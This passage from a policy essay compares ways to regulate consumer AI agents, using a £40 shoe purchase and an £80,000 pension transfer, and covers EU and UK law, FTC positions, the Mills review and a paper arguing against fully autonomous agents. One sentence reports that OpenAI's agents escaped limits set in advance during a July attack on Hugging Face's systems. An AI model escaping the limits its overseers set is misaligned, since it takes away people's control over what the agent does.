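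The EU's Data Act covers data from connected products, such as a washing machine that records how often it runs. The Act lets owners have this data sent to another company, for instance one whose agent orders detergent, but not to a gatekeeper such as Meta. Warner's draft has no such exclusion and would give Meta's agent the same access as a start-up's.

European payment law comes closest to a right to delegate. Since 2018, banks have had to let authorised outside services read customers' payment accounts and start payments, with the customer's consent and without a contract between the bank and the service. If a payment made this way was unauthorised, the bank normally refunds the customer at once and can recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. Services that start payments must hold insurance or a similar guarantee. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.

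Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers extend a similar approach to other markets through "smart data" schemes. Regulations for a scheme can make suppliers share a customer's data with an authorised service and let that service act for the customer. The Act creates no general right by itself and changes nothing in a market until ministers write regulations for that market.

| Law | Who must open up | What an outside service can do | Rule for losses |
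|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Platforms with over 50 million US customers | Whatever the user could do | None |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Designated gatekeepers | Receive the user's data | None specific to agents |
| EU and UK payment law | Banks and other payment account providers | Read accounts and start payments | Bank refunds first, then recovers from the service at fault |
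| UK smart data schemes | Suppliers named in regulations | Receive data and, where the scheme allows, act for the customer | Depends on the scheme |

The payment rules show that one law can require access and decide who bears the losses. They deal with an easier problem, though, because a bank can usually establish whether a customer authorised a payment, while it is harder to tell whether an agent chose the right insurance.

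Britain's approach will take longer to reach ordinary shops than a general right would. But ministers could begin with energy, insurance and savings, where people lose most by not switching and where regulators already supervise the suppliers. They could also set different rules for each sector, such as letting agents switch energy tariffs automatically but requiring approval for a new insurance policy.

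## Policies short of a right of access, from existing law to prohibition

Many people who want rules for agents don't propose requiring shops to admit them. British and American regulators mostly want companies to obey existing law, while some legal scholars want new duties for agents. Mills wants stronger controls where mistakes have serious consequences, and a few AI researchers think nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

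Two purchases help to compare these positions. In one, an agent buys a £40 pair of shoes online, which the buyer can return within 14 days. In the other, the agent moves an £80,000 pension pot with no guaranteed income to a provider whose yearly charge is 0.4 percentage points lower, saving £320 in the first year. The saver usually has 30 days to cancel the new plan, but the old provider doesn't have to take the money back.

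### Enforcing existing law

The members of the DRCF (the CMA, the FCA, the Information Commission's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom) published a joint statement on 30 October 2026 on how existing law applies to personal agents. That law includes rules on consumer protection, data protection, online safety, payments and cyber security. The statement added that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*.

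The DRCF (2026) published a sharper letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers on 16 November. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the complaint in it that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The regulators expect a company to check before launch whether its agent needs authorisation, and to guard against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. KBY Technologies adds that later changes to a product must meet the same requirements, and that banks and telecoms companies keep their duties to customers who act through an agent.

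The case for this position is that much of the harm people fear from agents is already unlawful. A provider that hides a commission or misleads its users breaks consumer law whether or not the law mentions AI, so regulators can act now, without guessing how the technology will develop. In the best example so far, Meta revised its UK terms in talks with the CMA and launched Muse eight days after the letter, and Parliament didn't have to pass a new law.

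That worked because Meta was willing to talk. Consumer law doesn't generally require a company to get permission before it launches a product, so if a company won't talk, the main deterrent is the penalty, which may be too small. Suppose a company offers a free agent and has a worldwide turnover of £10 million a year, half of it from hidden commissions. The CMA can fine it at most 10% of turnover, or £1 million, so the deterrent depends largely on whether the CMA also makes it compensate customers.

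The US Federal Trade Commission takes a similar view. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in April that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but shouldn't oversee the technology as a whole (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In September, he said that new powers might be worth considering once existing consumer and product liability law had proved insufficient. He also rejected talk of agents as independent actors, saying that when a tool does what someone told it to, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports these remarks in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* and expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised each task and within what limits.

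The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on steering, in which the agency says consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at "truthful and accurate outputs". According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the proposal would treat undisclosed steering away from the truth as deceptive, whether the motive is profit, influence over public opinion or compliance with a state law. On that reading, an agent that promises the best shoes but secretly ranks them by commission already breaks federal law.

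The same proposal would limit the rules states can add. The FTC argues that federal law overrides Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. So in the United States, relying on existing law can mean fewer rules than some states want.

These policies all depend on enforcement, and the BOTS Act is a discouraging precedent, with only a handful of cases in ten years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception unless the company has also broken a more specific rule or statute. Deception law is even harder to apply to honest mistakes, because an agent that misreads a pension document hasn't necessarily deceived anyone.

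Enforcement also can't fill gaps in the law. Britain's reimbursement scheme for bank transfer fraud, for instance, may not cover payments made by an agent that was deceived. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that US hacking law covers people who "intentionally access" a computer and doesn't extend neatly to what an agent does by itself. CMS calls the position of shopping agents under UK consumer law "uncertain and untested".

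British regulators partly accept this. In a March paper, the DRCF ruled out "my agent did it" as a defence but recognised that dividing liability among a model's maker, the company that builds a product on it and the business that uses that product is much harder than with ordinary software. According to Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, the Information Commission's Office said in October that it was discussing the limits of data protection law with the government, and it opened a six-week call for evidence on agents to help it write guidance and a statutory code.

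### New consumer-law duties for agents

In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the legal scholar Christoph Busch argues that Europe needs new rules because EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchase. The law requires the buyer to acknowledge the duty to pay, and whether software can do that for someone is unresolved. It limits and arranges information to suit human attention, which is irrelevant to a program that can read every page. It also protects people from manipulative website designs but gives their agents no equivalent protection.

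Busch wants lawmakers to first settle whether contracts made through agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them. Busch would then have the rules vary by type of agent, because an agent that asks before every purchase raises fewer problems than one that doesn't, and a marketplace's own agent raises different problems from an independent one.

The most original proposal, which the paper calls "compliance by protocol", is to build legal duties into the technical protocols that agents and shops use to communicate. For the shoes, the shop's message might have to include the full price, the delivery date and the cost of a return. The agent's reply might include proof that the buyer had agreed to spend up to £45. If the shop left out the return cost or charged £46, the order would fail automatically, without anyone having to complain or go to court.

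This would be very useful for facts that fit in a form field, but a protocol can't verify them, and a fake shop can fill in every field. A seller also can't fill in a field for whether a product suits a particular person. A pension provider can truthfully state its charges, its funds and any exit fee, and the transfer can still be wrong for a saver who is about to retire and can't afford a fall in the market.

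Bartholomew and Becher's proposals in The Regulatory Review focus more on the consumer. They suggest standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that show which sources an agent consults, how it weighs its recommendations and whether it favours affiliated sellers. They also want consumers to have the off button described earlier and to be able to move their preferences and history to a competing agent.

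A label helps people choose an agent, but it helps much less with purchases, because people have delegated those to the agent. The audit is probably more valuable than the label, since it would be useful even if only journalists and regulators read the results.

BEUC, the umbrella organisation for European consumer groups, has asked for broader duties. In *Towards European Digital Fairness* (2023), it called for companies to design digital services fairly from the start and to bear the burden of proving compliance more often. BEUC wrote this before shopping agents were widely available, but shifting the burden of proof suits disputes over such agents well, because the provider holds the agent's log.

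The European Commission would make such changes through the Digital Fairness Act. In July, CERRE expected the proposal in the third quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text before it becomes law, and companies then usually get time to prepare. Muse will therefore reach EU consumers on 7 December under the existing rules, and probably operate under them for some years.

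Busch accepts that early rules may misjudge a technology that is still changing, but considers delay the greater risk. The EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies dominated them, when intervening had become difficult and costly. But ChatGPT's checkout illustrates the risk of regulating early, since a detailed duty written for purchases inside the chat would have been largely irrelevant by March 2026, when OpenAI pulled back from them. Busch's first priority, deciding whether an agent's contracts are valid, carries little of this risk because it matters however agents end up working, while rules for the protocols carry more.

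Bartholomew and Becher propose giving every rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless lawmakers renew it. This prevents a bad rule from lasting for decades. But it also gives the industry a second chance to defeat a good one, and a company that expects a rule to lapse in three years has less reason to redesign its product.

### Stricter rules where mistakes are costly

Mills doesn't recommend a new AI law for finance. According to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the review's approach is to adapt existing rules as agents take over more of the work. This includes the tiered system described earlier, which keeps the strongest human control for large or important transactions.

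Requiring a human to check the system isn't enough by itself. The review questions whether a "human in the loop" can really challenge the system, and suggests that firms decide what the reviewer should see and how to record objections. How much checking is worthwhile depends on its cost and the errors it catches. Suppose a bad transfer would cost the saver £8,000, a tenth of the pension pot. The other figures in this table are also invented.

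| Check on the transfer | Cost to the saver | Bad transfers it catches | Worthwhile if the share of bad transfers exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tap on a notification | £1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| An hour with the documents | £20 | 50% | 0.5% |
| A paid adviser | £1,500 | 90% | 21% |

The adviser's fee would cancel out almost five years of savings on charges, so compulsory advice looks excessive for this pot unless agents are very bad at pensions. If the danger is a scam that takes the whole £80,000, the adviser becomes worthwhile once about 2% of transfers are scams. British law already makes a similar distinction by requiring savers to take regulated advice before giving up a guaranteed pension worth more than £30,000, and an agent can't skip that step.

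The FCA has begun to apply this approach to agents. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) appeared on 24 November, the day Muse launched in Britain, and sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and described good and poor practice. Freshfields reports that a parliamentary committee had asked the FCA in January for practical guidance by the end of the year on who is accountable when AI causes harm.

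This policy requires regulators to identify the costly mistakes in advance. Price is a poor guide, since travel insurance with a costly exclusion may be no more expensive than a pair of shoes. A workable rule would have to be based on the most the buyer could lose and whether they could undo the purchase in time.

Small, reversible actions can also add up. Mills considers what might happen if many agents continuously moved money to get each customer a better deal. Moving one ordinary savings account of £6,593 is easy to reverse and matters little to anyone else. If a million agents did it on the same afternoon, £6.6 billion would leave the customers' banks. A rule based on what each customer stands to lose would allow every transfer. The review proposes that the FCA build AI tools to spot patterns across many firms, in addition to supervising each one.

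Strict rules may not cover the agents people use. The FCA regulates particular activities, such as advising on investments, and a general-purpose chatbot can influence a decision without clearly carrying out any of them. About 26% of people in the review's research trusted such tools for financial advice, and few of them realised that the usual routes to compensation wouldn't apply. If an authorised pension firm has to slow its customers down and a chatbot doesn't, some savers will ask the chatbot instead.

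Freshfields reports that Mills's first recommendation addresses this gap. Within three to six months, the FCA should launch a review of how people use general-purpose AI for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Mills does not recommend extending the FCA's powers immediately. That is reasonable while the size of the problem is unknown, but it leaves the strictest controls on the companies that are already the most regulated.

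Firms may add their own restrictions in the meantime. According to the review, a pension provider that can't tell who would pay for a mistake by a customer's agent is likely to make the customer confirm each step personally. The agent would then save the customer little work, even when the transfer was safe.

### A free public service

The public-interest AI service that Mills recommends would not restrict anyone. It would be meant to help people understand and make decisions. Mills found the strongest demand for AI in areas where the service could do this, such as debt, pensions and investments.

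For the pension, such a public service could explain the charges, ask when the saver plans to retire and point out what a transfer might lose. It would earn no commission from the new provider. It would not help with the shoe purchase, and there seems to be no demand for a public agent that buys shoes.

The proposal assumes that people will use a public service if it is good and free. Britain has tested this with Pension Wise, which offers free guidance to people aged 50 and over. Of the pension pots accessed for the first time in 2020–21, only about 14% belonged to savers who had used the service first. An AI version would be available at any hour without an appointment, which should help. But the government would probably have to offer it through services people already use, for instance by letting commercial agents consult it before they act.

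Public ownership doesn't remove every conflict of interest either. British governments have wanted pension funds to invest more in British companies, and a minister could be tempted to make the service favour funds that do. The service would need to be independent of ministers as well as pension providers. Someone would also have to answer for its mistakes, since losing £8,000 to bad guidance harms a saver just as much when the guidance is free and public.

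Loosemore raises the related question of how the UK government will respond to agents that use public services for citizens. As of mid-November, nobody senior in government had published a position. Ministers haven't said, for example, whether a saver's agent may look up a state pension forecast before recommending a transfer.

### Banning some uses, or full autonomy

The best-known argument for a ban is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face. They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the top, the system can write and run new code beyond limits people set in advance.

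Mitchell and colleagues then consider values such as safety, privacy, accuracy and security, and argue that the risks to people grow as the system gains control. An inaccurate answer can do far more damage if the system acts on it than if a person reads it first. They cite Cold War false alarms in which computers reported incoming missiles and people prevented a disaster by checking other evidence. They conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous systems, since partly autonomous ones can deliver many of the benefits while people keep control.

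The July attack on Hugging Face's own systems gave the argument some support, because OpenAI's agents had escaped limits that people set in advance.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument is much weaker against an agent that buys shoes without asking. If the agent has a card that works at one shop and stops at £45, it acts alone but within firm limits that someone else set. Mitchell and colleagues object to systems that can escape such limits. Their paper therefore supports secure payment controls more than an approval screen for every purchase. The approval screen also depends on people noticing mistakes, and in the experiments described earlier, they often didn't.

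A ban on development would also come late, because agents that write and run code are now ordinary products, and OpenClaw users run them at home. Governments could still stop companies from connecting such agents to bank accounts, a narrower rule that is much easier to enforce.

A general ban on consumer agents has very little support among the people who would have to introduce one. The DRCF's members, the FTC, Busch and Mills all assume that agents will be available and argue about the conditions. Mills recalls his mother saying "you cannot switch it off", and reports that nearly everyone consulted agreed, including the sceptics. The review drew on 140 written submissions and on meetings with finance, technology and consumer groups, so this isn't a measure of public opinion. Most adults in the review's survey wouldn't use a financial AI that acted alone, but that doesn't mean they want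 to ban others from using one.

Limits on full autonomy have wider support. Mills thinks full autonomy is unlikely to fit current regulation or what British society wants. Some particular uses are already banned. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This ban might cover an agent that pressed indebted people to borrow more.

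A reasonable rule for pensions might let an agent compare and explain options but never send the transfer. This would stop a hijacked agent from emptying a retirement fund. It would be less effective against bad advice, because people often follow the advice they are given. Members of the British Steel pension scheme signed the forms themselves after getting advice from human advisers, and the FCA's review found nearly half of that advice unsuitable.

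### The shoes and the pension

The policies agree more about the shoes than about the pension.

| Policy | £40 shoes | £80,000 pension pot |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing law | The agent may buy them within its mandate | The agent's provider will generally need FCA authorisation, and the old pension provider must check for signs of a scam |
| New consumer-law duties | As above, with price, return terms and consent recorded in a standard form | As above, with an audited statement of whom the agent favours |
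| Stricter rules for costly mistakes | No approval below the buyer's limit | The saver approves after seeing the charges and anything the transfer would lose |
| Public service | No effect | Free guidance first, and then the saver decides |
| Ban on acting without approval | The buyer approves every pair | The saver approves, or the agent may only prepare the forms |

In the shoe example, only the ban changes who makes the decision. The new duties would give the buyer better evidence in a dispute, but few people would need it because the shoes can be returned.

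For a pension transfer, it matters whether a policy prevents mistakes or only corrects them afterwards. Existing law does some of both. If a transfer shows certain warning signs, the old provider must refuse it or send the saver to a guidance appointment, which an agent can't complete for them. If the new scheme is honest but unsuitable, the transfer may go through, and the saver then has to claim compensation, perhaps only after retiring. A compulsory approval screen would come before the transfer, but the saver would catch only the problems they could recognise. In cases like this, public guidance and a stricter rule work better together.

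The British version of Muse currently requires approval for every purchase, which is the strictest of these options for the shoes and goes further than a risk-based rule would require. An extra tap for a £40 order takes almost no effort, but it encourages users to approve by reflex. If the same app later shows an approval request about the pension, that request should look different from the one for the shoes.
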